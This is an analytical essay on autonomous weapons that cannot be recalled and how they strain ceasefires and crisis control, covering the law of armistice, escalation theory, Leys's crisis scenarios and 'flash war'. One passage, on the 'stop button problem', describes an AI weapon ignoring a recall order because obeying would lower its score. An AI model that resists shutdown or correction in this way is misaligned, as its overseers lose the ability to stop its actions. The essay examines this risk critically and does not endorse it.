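# Autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled: effects on ceasefires and crisis de-escalation

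## What recalling a weapon means and why a ceasefire depends on it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The category includes both old devices such as mines and recent armed drones, some of which can complete an attack without a working link to the people who launched them. This makes it harder to stop a war or to keep a crisis from becoming one. A government can agree to cease fire at noon, pass the order to every unit, and still have weapons in the air a few minutes later that cannot receive it.

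Suppose that at 11:20 a crew launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. This one can fly for an hour. At 11:35 it enters enemy jamming and the crew loses contact, but its software keeps comparing the camera image with stored patterns of military vehicles. At 11:50 the two governments sign a ceasefire that takes effect at noon. The crew hears about it before noon but has no way to stop the drone, which may still find and attack a truck until its battery dies at 12:20.

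The crew has no way to recall the drone. Recall here means that a weapon already sent out receives and obeys an order to stop before it attacks, whether it then flies home or drops into a field. A weapon's unrecallable period is the time during which it can still attack but no order can stop it. In this example, that period runs from 11:35 to 12:20, and its last twenty minutes fall inside the ceasefire.

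The timetable is hypothetical, but the equipment is close to what Russia and Ukraine already fly. Russia's V2U drone can stay in the air for up to an hour at 60 km/h and strike without human intervention, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. A defence source told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, that the Hornet's range exceeds 200 km, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can select its own target even without a connection, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War in a FRANCE 24 report that Modern Ghana republished as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

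None of this shows how many Hornets struck a target they had selected themselves while out of contact. Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. But Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in one test around mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications link, searched, and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this.

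Janes has also described Ukrainian drones for which the operator picks the target and the onboard computer finishes the attack if jamming interferes. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* does not count drones that lock on in this way as autonomous weapons. It reserves the term for weapons that strike when their sensors detect something matching a generalized target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. Mines and some loitering munitions meet this definition. A drone locked on to a chosen tank may also be impossible to recall, but usually only during its final run, and a person has already seen the target. The harder case is the communication-independent weapon, meaning an autonomous weapon that can complete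 an attack with no working link to its operator.

Militaries accept the loss of contact because insisting on a link would often mean giving up the attack. Jamming along the front has pushed Ukrainian pilots to rely on onboard AI, and one pilot told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have failed without it (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Weather and terrain also interrupt signals, so Ukraine's special operations forces now fit backup navigation to their medium-range drones, Trench Art (2026) reports. Radio transmissions also reveal the sender's position, so crews sometimes choose to stay silent. Under water they have almost no choice, because seawater absorbs most radio signals within a short distance.

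### The path of a halt order

A halt order passes from a political leader to a military commander, then to the operator, and finally to the weapon, and it can fail at any of these four points.

The simplest failure is a halt order that arrives late. Leaders negotiate up to the last minute, and each step down the chain takes time. If each of the three hand-offs in the example took five minutes, an order given at 11:50 would reach the drone at 12:05, even with every radio working. Belligerents may also fire more as the deadline approaches, which puts the most weapons in flight just when the halt is due. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States carried out more than 800 strikes in the hours before its ceasefire with Iran in April 2026 (Military Times, *US forces will be ‘hanging around’ Middle East after Iran ceasefire*, 2026).

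An order sent in time may still not arrive, whether it is meant for people or machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran ceasefire deal frays as attacks continue; Trump's peace terms remain unclear* (2026) reports that when Gulf states described Iranian missile and drone attacks on the first day of the same ceasefire, Hegseth said ceasefires sometimes take time to take hold and advised Iran to find a carrier pigeon for its troops in remote locations. He later called Iran's command and control "highly degraded", according to The Zambian Observer's *Iran highly motivated to maintain ceasefire*. These are an opponent's statements and don't establish that any particular attack came from a unit that had missed the order, and some or all of the attacks may have been deliberate. Still, a messenger can at least go looking for an isolated unit, which isn't possible with a drone.

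A weapon may reject a recall order even when the message reaches it. If a drone accepted any halt signal, the enemy could stop it by broadcasting one. Designers therefore have reason to make the weapon check where the message came from, and a genuine order may fail that check if its code is outdated or jamming has garbled it. Other weapons cannot receive orders at all, so they cannot be recalled from the moment they are launched. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes an AI version of Russia's Molniya drone that has a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna, and that handles navigation, search and the final attack run by itself.

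Last, the order may arrive after the weapon has committed to its attack. A drone flying at the V2U's 60 km/h covers its final 200 metres in twelve seconds. An operator who gets the order during that time has only seconds to understand it and act on it, and the drone may no longer be able to turn away.

This last failure can occur without jamming. A weapon can be in perfect contact with its operator and still detect, select and strike a target faster than a person can intervene, so a better radio would help with a lost link but not with this problem. Small Wars Journal focuses on this danger, warning that decisions made at machine speed leave little room for judgment or deliberate efforts to de-escalate. The ICRC observes that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use, with the main exception of mines, and can intervene. But an operator who can switch the system off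 may only be able to prevent the next attack. Speed defeats recall for the few seconds of each engagement, while a lost link can leave a weapon beyond recall for as long as its fuel or battery lasts.

### What a ceasefire needs

A ceasefire is an agreement or order to stop fighting from a stated time, whether or not the parties have settled peace terms. To keep one, each side needs to know the time, tell its troops, and have enough control over its forces for the order to take effect. The older legal word is armistice. Usage varies, but according to *The Armistice in International Law*, a legal monograph, armistices, truces and ceasefires all suspend hostilities, and a typical armistice agreement includes an effective date and time.

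The main treaty text on armistices is Articles 36 to 41 of the regulations annexed to the Hague *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907). Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties set no duration, either may resume fighting at any time, provided it gives the enemy the agreed warning. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expressed the same idea in April 2026 when he said "a ceasefire is a pause". Article 37 allows an armistice to be general, covering the belligerents' operations everywhere, or local, covering only certain forces within a fixed radius. Long-range drones complicate local armistices, since a crew well outside the radius could send a munition with the Hornet's range into the middle of it.

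Article 38 requires the parties to notify the competent authorities and the troops of the armistice officially and "in good time". Hostilities stop immediately after the notification or on the date fixed. The article does not define "good time" in hours. In 1907, telling the troops generally meant telling whoever could stop the shooting, but this is not necessarily true with a communication-independent weapon. In the example, the drone crew received proper notice before noon, so its government has arguably done everything Article 38 requires, yet the drone continues searching. A fixed start time would have solved the problem only if the government had stopped launches by eleven o'clock, which would have required knowing by then that a signature was coming.

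Under Article 40, any serious violation by one party gives the other the right to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume hostilities immediately. Under Article 41, if private persons break the terms on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only punishment of the offenders and, if necessary, compensation. A strike by the stray drone is hardly the act of a private person, since soldiers launched it and Article 3 of the Convention makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Article 40 makes no exception for a violation that the government tried to prevent. On a plain reading, a strike at 12:10 therefore falls under Article 40 if the damage is serious enough.

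The case is complicated because the soldiers acted before the ceasefire. The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it. On that view, this attack would have begun at 11:20, when fighting was still allowed, and ended during the ceasefire. But the ICRC takes that position in order to apply the rules that protect civilians, not to interpret armistices, so it hardly excuses the strike. If anything, it makes the users responsible from the moment of launch. The ICRC holds that they must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike, and a ceasefire expected within the hour seems to be one of them.

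But the injured party can decline to use the right that Article 40 gives it. By early May 2026, Iran had fired on commercial ships nine times, seized two container ships and attacked US forces more than ten times since the April ceasefire began. Caine still judged all of this to be below the threshold for restarting major combat operations, and Hegseth insisted that the ceasefire held, according to Jewish Insider's *Iran ceasefire not over, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says* (2026). So even repeated violations need not end a ceasefire, because the other side decides how to respond.

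A ceasefire requires each side to control its own forces. Weapons that cannot be recalled strain this requirement more than any other, but decentralized command can strain it too. Military Times describes Iran's decentralized command structure as built to survive the loss of its leaders. Units that can keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters are useful in war, but for much the same reason, headquarters may find them harder to stop. A drone that operates without communications presents the same tradeoff in a single weapon.

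### Three kinds of escalation

Whether a late strike matters depends partly on how it relates to escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, so one side can see an act as escalation while the other sees it as routine. The monograph distinguishes three ways escalation happens.

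Deliberate escalation is the familiar kind, in which a state crosses a threshold more or less on purpose because it hopes to gain from it. Germany, for example, used unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of crippling the British war economy, but this helped bring the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation happens when someone acts deliberately without expecting others to see the act as escalatory. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. It was the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw it as a major escalation.

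Accidental escalation results from an act that leaders did not intend. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. *Dangerous Thresholds* also classes as accidental those cases in which forces act against their leaders' intent because someone failed to give or receive an order clearly. The drone at 12:10 nearly fits this description, although the launch was intentional, and so was the choice to buy a weapon that keeps going without a link. The monograph allows that a policy can make accidents more likely without being escalatory in itself. The classification matters in practice because threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose but cannot stop a drone that the government has no means of reaching.

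Accidents have usually not led to wider wars. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) notes that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorization. But a ceasefire may be more fragile than a peace, because both sides are already armed, deployed and suspicious, and because holding fire is a form of signaling, the use of action or restraint to tell an opponent what one intends. Sacks (2023) stresses in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that a signal works only if the other side receives it and interprets it as the sender meant. A strike during a ceasefire interferes with the signal that holding fire is meant to send.

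### Four views of the problem

Some think that weapons that cannot be recalled endanger both ceasefires and crisis stability (the degree to which opponents in a crisis can avoid war without feeling pressed to strike first). One reason is involuntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement it meant to keep because it could not control its own forces. Others think this is an old problem, familiar from mines and from every army with slow communications, and that it is limited in time because batteries and fuel run out. A more contrarian view is that being unable to stop can strengthen deterrence, since an attacker who knows that nobody can call off the response has more reason not to provoke it. And some think engineers can remove the danger through design. One option is self-deactivation, in which a timer, an exhausted battery or a similar device makes the weapon harmless by itself.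 Another is expiring authorization, a permission to attack that lapses after a set time unless a new signal renews it.

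## The case that weapons beyond recall endanger ceasefires and crisis control

The worry about weapons that cannot be recalled resembles an older worry about generals. In October 1950, as UN forces advanced into North Korea, President Truman approved instructions telling General Douglas MacArthur to keep going if Chinese troops appeared, as long as MacArthur judged that he had a reasonable chance of success. By mid-November, Truman's main advisers thought MacArthur had spread his forces dangerously thin, but none of them asked the president to change the instructions. A Chinese offensive then drove the UN army into a long retreat. In *Presidential Control of Force*, Alexander George (1967) concludes from this that a president must keep tight control over every decision that affects the nature and scope of a limited war.

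### Political control

George then turns to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers compared a naval blockade of Cuba with an air strike on the Soviet missile sites there. He uses accounts of their meetings to derive seven requirements for using force in a crisis without losing control of it. His list applies readily to autonomous weapons, though he was not writing about them.

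| George's requirement | What it asks for | Effect of a weapon beyond recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential control | The president authorizes each step, and can monitor and alter it as politics change | Leaders can authorize the launch but cannot alter what follows |
| Clear demonstration | The use of force fits the specific demand made of the opponent | A strike after the opponent has complied contradicts the demand |
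| Confidence and discrimination | Small forces do the job accurately, with little collateral damage | Depends on the weapon's accuracy |
| No pressure to escalate | The opponent has no urgent need to hit back | Depends mainly on what the weapon hits |
| Diplomacy alongside force | Proposals and talks can precede, accompany or follow each military move | Negotiators cannot offer to suspend the attack |
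| Pauses | The opponent gets time to think, without "noise" from other actions | A strike may fall inside the pause |
| No appearance of large-scale war | The opponent does not mistake the move for the start of a wider war | Depends on the number of weapons and their targets |

Weapons that cannot be recalled most clearly violate the requirements for presidential control and pauses, and they do so for as long as they remain beyond recall. George does not fault the air strike on these two requirements. Kennedy's advisers rejected it as an opening move because it failed the other five. They chose the blockade partly because it allowed control and pauses. Kennedy could slow it down to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to think, or speed it up to add pressure. If the navy had enforced the blockade with torpedoes that waited on the seabed and attacked any approaching freighter, Kennedy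 would have lost that ability and the blockade would have been much less appealing.

People can also interpret vague orders in ways that present machines cannot. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) gives the example of troops who must defend a territorial claim but not start a war. A lieutenant can apply that instruction to an incident that nobody foresaw, whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even when the programming no longer makes sense. Leaders who use such systems in a crisis therefore commit themselves to actions specified beforehand, which they could still change if they had a working link to the weapons.

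Leaders might not choose such a weapon for a move that needs careful control. George's list is a test for choosing between options, and a president who applied it could see the problem and pick something else, as Kennedy did. The harder case is a weapon that a commander launched for sound military reasons before anyone was looking for a way out. George also takes his list from a single crisis that ended well, and he warns that favourable circumstances helped. Even with a link to the weapon, leaders may miss the chance to stop it. In Korea the means of recall existed, and George thinks there was probably time to pull MacArthur's forces back if Truman had acted promptly.

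### A pause that invites an attack

Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if a state scales down its operations to show restraint or make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to the lull by attacking.

Suppose two states, North and South, are fighting along a river. South has drones in the air that have lost contact with their crews and are programmed to fly towards any gap in North's air defences.

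1. At 06:00 North cuts its attacks from ten an hour to two and switches off its forward radars, hoping that South will take this as an offer to talk.
2. South's leaders notice and are inclined to respond in kind, but they need until 08:00 to confirm the reports and agree among themselves.
3. At 06:20 South's drones detect that the radars have gone silent. They fly through the gap and destroy six launchers that they could not have reached an hour earlier.
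4. North's leaders see that they eased off and lost more equipment. They conclude that South has rejected the offer or taken advantage of it, and at 07:30 they resume at twenty attacks an hour.
5. At 08:00 South's leaders, who were about to order a halt, learn of the heaviest attack of the week and drop the idea.

South's leaders did not intend the strike on the launchers, so it counts as accidental escalation, while North's reply was deliberate. North has also learned that restraint leaves it worse off, so it is less likely to show restraint again. If the link had worked, South could have ordered its drones to hold for two hours while it decided what to do.

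Laird also considers the opposite signal, in which North moves launchers forward to show that it will not give way. South's weapons might treat the movement only as preparation for an imminent attack. Johnson makes much the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* and adds that a system built to pursue tactical advantage may ignore the signal.

This argument assumes that the weapon can detect a lull and is programmed to exploit one. A drone that only compares camera images with stored pictures of vehicles does neither, so it attacks at the same rate whether or not the enemy has paused. That still spoils the pause, because North stops and South apparently doesn't, but it is a failure to reciprocate rather than a new offensive. The argument fits coordinated swarms that search for weak points better than it fits a single loitering munition.

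The argument also holds only if machines judge lulls worse than people do, and people misjudge them too. In early November 1950, Chinese troops in Korea fought several sharp engagements and then broke contact. George writes that MacArthur took this as a sign that China might be leaving the war or had only limited aims, and went ahead with his advance to the Chinese border. Laird accepts that signals are hard to interpret even when humans make every decision. He expects machines to magnify the difficulty, which is plausible, but he supports this with reasoning rather than a test.

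### Promising to stop

The same loss of control is a problem in negotiations because it can lead to involuntary defection, in which a party breaks an agreement it meant to keep. A threat to keep attacking until the enemy stops works only if the enemy believes that the attacks will end once it complies. A government that cannot recall its weapons can make this threat, but it cannot fully assure the enemy that the attacks will end, even if it is sincere and the enemy believes that it is.

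A rough calculation shows when weapons that cannot be recalled could prevent a ceasefire. Let F be the losses one side expects from another week of fighting, L the losses it expects from the enemy's stray weapons if both governments stop, and V the extra losses it risks by standing down. Stopping is worthwhile if L + V is less than F. If F is 500, L is 5 and V is 50, the side accepts the ceasefire. If F is still 500 but L is 300 and V is 250, it fights on, even though neither government has lied. Each side can reduce its own V by keeping its air defences on and its troops dispersed, but its enemy may see this as readiness to resume the war, which raises the enemy's V.

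In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Nathan Leys (2018) describes a scenario involving such a failure. An autonomous US aircraft fires on an autonomous Chinese air-defence system in the South China Sea. The clash destroys both machines, along with any logs that might have explained it, and a war begins. The United States sends out a few autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they encounter. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications and command network in the Pacific. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire, but while the two governments are negotiating an armistice, a submersible that is still out of contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. US officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

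Leys compares the submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting long after the Second World War ended. He argues that Japan could still credibly promise peace because those holdouts were essentially harmless. But he concludes that weapons that can sink a cruiser could force a crisis to escalate by making it "impossible to credibly de-escalate".

"Impossible" is too strong, because an imperfect promise can still be worth accepting. Leys has China walk out in the story but doesn't argue that it would. A country that has lost one cruiser might still expect to lose far more by going back to war. The scenario is persuasive because nobody can say how many more ships the submersibles will sink, or when they will stop, so China cannot put an upper limit on L. The United States could offer a narrower promise that it can keep: to launch nothing more, to disclose where it sent the remaining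 submersibles, and to help warn ships away. But the disclosure would reveal military secrets, and the submersibles might have moved since.

The philosopher Heather Roff, quoted in *The Automation of Authority*, draws a much broader conclusion. She argues that even a clearly defensive war fails proportionality if the defender knowingly plans to use lethal autonomous systems, partly because of their likely effect on ending the war. Proportionality here means that the harm of going to war must not outweigh the good it can achieve. The effect on ending a war surely varies with the weapon, though. A submersible that hunts for weeks could wreck an armistice, while a drone with ten minutes of battery left would rarely fly long enough to do so.

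### Leys's other crises

In Leys's second scenario, the communication link is also down, but because the operators chose to cut it. The United States replaces its troops near the border between the two Koreas with robotic sentries. South Korea doubts that Washington would go to war over broken machines, so the United States programs the sentries to strike North Korean targets if enough North Korean soldiers cross. To convince South Korea that it won't back out, it also programs the system to cut all communication with US commanders as soon as it triggers a strike. Unlike in the submersible scenario, where leaders have already decided to stop fighting, the strike here may come before leaders have decided to fight. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set off the system and start a war that leaders might otherwise have avoided.

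The remaining scenarios do not depend on a broken link, and they are less gloomy. In one, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia blames a possible malfunction in the autonomous targeting system, which nobody can verify. Turkey wants the United States, its NATO ally, to retaliate. Leys points out that the possibility of an accident gives the United States a face-saving reason to ask for inspections instead of retaliating. Leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible, however, and retaliate to protect their credibility.

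The ability to recall a weapon matters after an accident as well as before one. An accident calms this crisis but wrecks the talks over the submersibles, partly because the United States is looking for a way out of this crisis. Russia can also switch the battery off, withdraw it and let inspectors examine it, so it can back an apology with proof that the danger is over. US officials can apologize for the cruiser just as sincerely, but they have no such proof to offer.

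In another of Leys's scenarios, an unmanned US aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has flown too close to a piloted jet that the US aircraft is escorting. Nobody dies, which lowers the pressure for revenge, but both governments respond by sending more unmanned patrols. Leys thinks autonomous weapons may make such crises more frequent but less dangerous. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), however, argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes war less politically damaging, which makes low-intensity conflict between comparable powers more likely, and that such conflicts risk growing into wider ones. Leys's last case is a humanitarian intervention, in which stealthy autonomous aircraft let a president enforce a red line without risking pilots.

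Leys calls his scenarios illustrative rather than predictive. They show how a weapon beyond recall could ruin a ceasefire, but not how often it would. He asks researchers to run parallel crisis simulations with and without autonomous weapons, and RAND has since put autonomous systems into a wargame. He advises the United States to emphasize these weapons only where they do not seriously compromise its ability to bargain in a crisis.

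### Flash war

Opposing autonomous weapons might also respond to each other so quickly that a fight grows before any person understands what is happening. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, calls this a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, by analogy with the sudden "flash crashes" that automated trading can cause. Armed forces have a reason to take the risk. Scharre's essay *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) accepts that letting machines run the battlefield has clear competitive advantages, since the side that reacts faster has always had an edge.

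Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a crisis might turn into fighting by accident. Two states in a severe crisis deploy swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and waiting may mean losing the swarm. One side's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, its swarm fires, and the other swarm fires back. The two states cannot rule this out by testing, because adversaries don't test their latest software together.

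Altmann and Sauer cite a case from April 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers, each reacting to the other, pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Two simple rules, neither of which looks absurd by itself, can produce such a result. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $23 million in the 58th round. The same arithmetic applies to weapons. If each attack by North's machines provokes an average of 1.2 from South's, and each of those provokes 1.1 in return, the exchange grows by about a third every round. If both numbers are 0.9, it dies out.

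Their more serious example is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, which according to Johnson wiped out a trillion dollars of value within minutes. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading and stopped the slide. Altmann and Sauer compare the crash with Cold War false alarms, when early-warning systems reported nuclear attacks because of sunlight on clouds or a training tape loaded by mistake. People had time to check those alarms because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours, but a swarm a few kilometres away would leave them no time to check.

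Johnson, like Altmann and Sauer, recognizes that the analogy fails in one respect. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no authority above two hostile states can halt their weapons. The states could agree on some rules themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which governments would share information about the systems they deploy. That might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not stop fighting that had already begun.

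In another respect, though, the analogy exaggerates the danger. A price can keep rising, but swarms run out of munitions, so the escalation stops when one side has no weapons left within range. People then have to decide whether to send more. A flash war is easier to imagine as the first few minutes of a war than as a whole war, although the damage in those minutes could be serious. Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems, command posts or sensors, which might leave a government thinking it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

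A flash war also requires both sides to have such weapons, place them close together and let them return fire without human approval. Altmann and Sauer expect competition to push states towards this, but say the mechanism would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons. Their evidence for runaway interaction comes from commerce rather than combat. The thesis *Autonomous weapons and stability*, which examines more than 50 military and cyber systems, concludes that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would be new in warfare, and that their effects on crisis stability, escalation control and war termination remain largely underexplored.

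A better communications link would not help with a problem of speed. A lone drone that has lost contact is unlikely to start a flash war, since it has one warhead and cannot pass an alarm to others. CNAS ties speed to both the start and the end of wars, warning that a war becomes much harder to end if machines fight faster than humans can respond. For a ceasefire at a fixed hour, though, a drone that has lost contact is still the more immediate problem.

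### An order received and ignored

An autonomous weapon may also receive a recall order in time and carry on. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives an example in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a crisis has eased, but its software treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs". The paper calls this the stop button problem.

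The idea comes from AI safety research. Suppose designers train a system to maximize a score and award it one point for every hour it holds a position. If it obeys a recall, it earns nothing more, but if it holds on for another ten hours, it earns ten points. A system that chooses the action it expects to score highest will ignore the order, even if it has no fear of being switched off and no wish to disobey. Designers can try to change the scoring so that the system loses no points by obeying. They can also put the recall outside the system's control, for example with a separate circuit that disarms the warhead.

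The danger arises only if the software weighs the recall order against its goal and no separate mechanism enforces the order. Nothing in the public descriptions of the V2U or the Hornet suggests that their software weighs orders this way. The concern would be more pressing if armed forces gave control of weapons to AI agents that make their own plans to achieve a goal.

Colijn and Podar give no example of a fielded weapon, or a prototype in testing, that ignored a recall order because its AI resisted shutdown. In their summary table they write that AI "resists shutdown", but in the text they say only that it may do so under specific conditions. Their evidence supports the more cautious wording. Even a confirmed report of a drone flying on after a recall would not show that its AI had resisted shutdown, because a drone that had rejected an outdated code would behave the same way.

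## The case that the problem is old and limited in time

An artillery crew that hears of a ceasefire while its shell is in the air cannot stop the shell. A ballistic missile steers by its own instruments after launch and needs no further orders. Older torpedoes ran until they hit something or used up their fuel, though submarines can guide many modern ones by wire. A sea mine can sink a ship long after it was laid. For well over a century, governments have agreed to ceasefires with such weapons in use. On this view, a drone that has lost its link is a recent example of an old problem, and what matters is how long it stays dangerous, not whether it is autonomous.

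The political scientist Michael Horowitz comes closest to making this argument, although he writes mainly about nuclear stability. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo designed to cross an ocean. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take more than 36 hours to reach New York, and the paper warns that this could complicate efforts to end a war. It attributes the danger less to automation than to other aspects of the weapon's design and use. Horowitz and his colleagues also saw no evidence that Poseidon can select its own target, so it may not count as an autonomous weapon. But if it can't receive orders on the way, it would be beyond recall for that entire trip, whereas Russia's V2U drone, which can choose its own targets, can fly for only an hour.

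Human forces have also been hard to stop. Before the telegraph, a government that sent a fleet abroad might need weeks to reach it with new orders. Long-distance communication has since let leaders concentrate command at the top. Leys counts this among the biggest changes in military operations over that period, but he notes that commanders have never had perfect contact with troops in the field. Troops who get an order may still disobey it. Horowitz's 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes in war, and that relying less on them might improve performance. Drones don't act out of revenge, and they can operate only until their batteries run out.

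Some of the Japanese holdouts, though, lasted into the 1970s, far longer than any drone's battery would, yet did little harm. So besides how long a weapon stays active, its chance of finding a target in that time and the damage it then does must matter too.

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of one of his talks, says autonomous weapons might affect deterrence and stability because they may act faster and may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. The comparison with shells and mines concerns only the loss of control. A shell does not react to the enemy's shells, so we can't infer from armies' experience with artillery whether two swarms might set each other off.

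### Would armed forces buy weapons they can't stop?

Horowitz's 2026 article also gives a reason to expect few long-lived weapons of this kind. Militaries like full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and leaders want to stay free to change course when a conflict might escalate. Horowitz doubts that most countries would build uncrewed nuclear systems if they thought this would reduce their control, but concedes that Russia is a large exception.

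This reasoning is weaker for cheap conventional weapons. Losing control of a nuclear torpedo could be catastrophic, but a general who loses contact with a loitering munition may lose only a drone worth a few thousand dollars. Russia's AI version of the Molniya has no control antenna, which suggests that its designers didn't think recall was worth the extra weight, cost or exposure to jamming.

Even with nuclear weapons, countries weigh their wish for control against other fears. Horowitz and his co-authors argued in 2019 that the more a country doubts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more attractive risky forms of autonomy may look. They also mention hacking. Cutting a vehicle's communication links and making it fully autonomous closes off some of the ways an enemy could break in, but it also makes the vehicle impossible to recall. Leys adds that a large fleet of drones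 exchanging data with operators may need more radio capacity, and more people, than an army has. A country could sensibly do without a link for any of these reasons without wanting a weapon that nobody can stop.

### The record of accidents

People who think the danger is exaggerated can also point out that stray attacks seldom lead to wider wars. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, lists accidents and loss of control among the six. According to a summary by RAND, where all four work, it concludes that the six are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further.

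This is good evidence that one stray drone will not start a world war. It is less reassuring about ceasefires, because the old war can resume without anyone starting a new one. Human oversight can also act as a safeguard only before the launch or after the strike, because no one can intervene while the weapon is beyond recall.

Horowitz and colleagues go further and write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. They are discussing how nuclear-armed states have tried to prevent a catastrophe. The claim would be wrong about war in general, because the mistaken bombing of London in 1940 did lead to escalation. They themselves accept that states have escalated unintentionally, both in crises and during wars.

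### From a minute to decades

The time a weapon stays beyond recall varies widely, and it is longest under water. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examines underwater drones with a range of more than 1,000 km. Because they must stay submerged and quiet, they would depend heavily on instructions programmed before the mission. They are much slower than aerial drones but can stay in position for longer, and some would carry explosives. They are still in development, and nobody has used them in combat. The much older American CAPTOR is a torpedo in a capsule that waits under water until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship.

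Some of the figures below are published estimates, while others are simple calculations from assumed speeds and distances.

| Weapon | Time it can spend beyond recall | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | About a minute | Flight over 20 km, ignoring air resistance |
| Drone locked on to a target by onboard guidance, as in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 | About two minutes | Last 2 km at 60 km/h; both figures are assumptions |
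| Ballistic missile | 10 to 30 minutes | Altmann and Sauer |
| Loitering munition | Up to an hour | Euromaidan Press, for the V2U |
| Cruise missile without a data link | About 75 minutes | 1,000 km at an assumed 800 km/h |
| Poseidon, if it cannot receive orders | More than a day and a half | Horowitz and colleagues, for a run to New York |
| Long-range underwater drone | More than eight days | Range from Garlauskas, at an assumed 5 km/h; longer if it waits in one place |
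| Encapsulated torpedo such as CAPTOR | Until a target comes, its power fails or a timer disarms it | Leys, for how it waits |
| Naval mine | Years or even decades without a working timer | Mines from the world wars still turn up at sea |

A forgotten mine can stay dangerous for a decade, several million times as long as a shell. The V2U, which is autonomous, stays dangerous for longer than one kind of missile and less time than another, and neither kind is usually autonomous. This supports the view that autonomy is a poor guide to how long the danger lasts.

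But a weapon's autonomy is connected to how long it stays dangerous. A weapon aimed at a fixed point can stay in motion only for as long as it takes to get there. This limits shells, ballistic missiles and even Poseidon, if it goes straight to its target. A weapon that can wait and detect a target for itself stays dangerous until its power or working parts fail. Autonomy doesn't make every weapon long-lived, but a weapon can hardly threaten passing ships for months without at least the crude autonomy of a mine.

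An aimed weapon is also easier to warn about. If a government cannot stop a missile it fired at a command post fifteen minutes before a ceasefire, it can telephone the other side and name the building, and people could get out in time. A government with a searching drone in the air can name only the area and perhaps the kinds of vehicle the drone attacks.

The communication-independent weapons known from Ukraine mostly belong near the short end of the table. The AI version of the Molniya cannot be recalled once launched, but like the V2U it is dangerous only while in the air. Ukraine's Hornet has a longer range, but at an assumed 100 km/h it would fly 200 km in a straight line in two hours. For these weapons, the problem is plainly limited in time.

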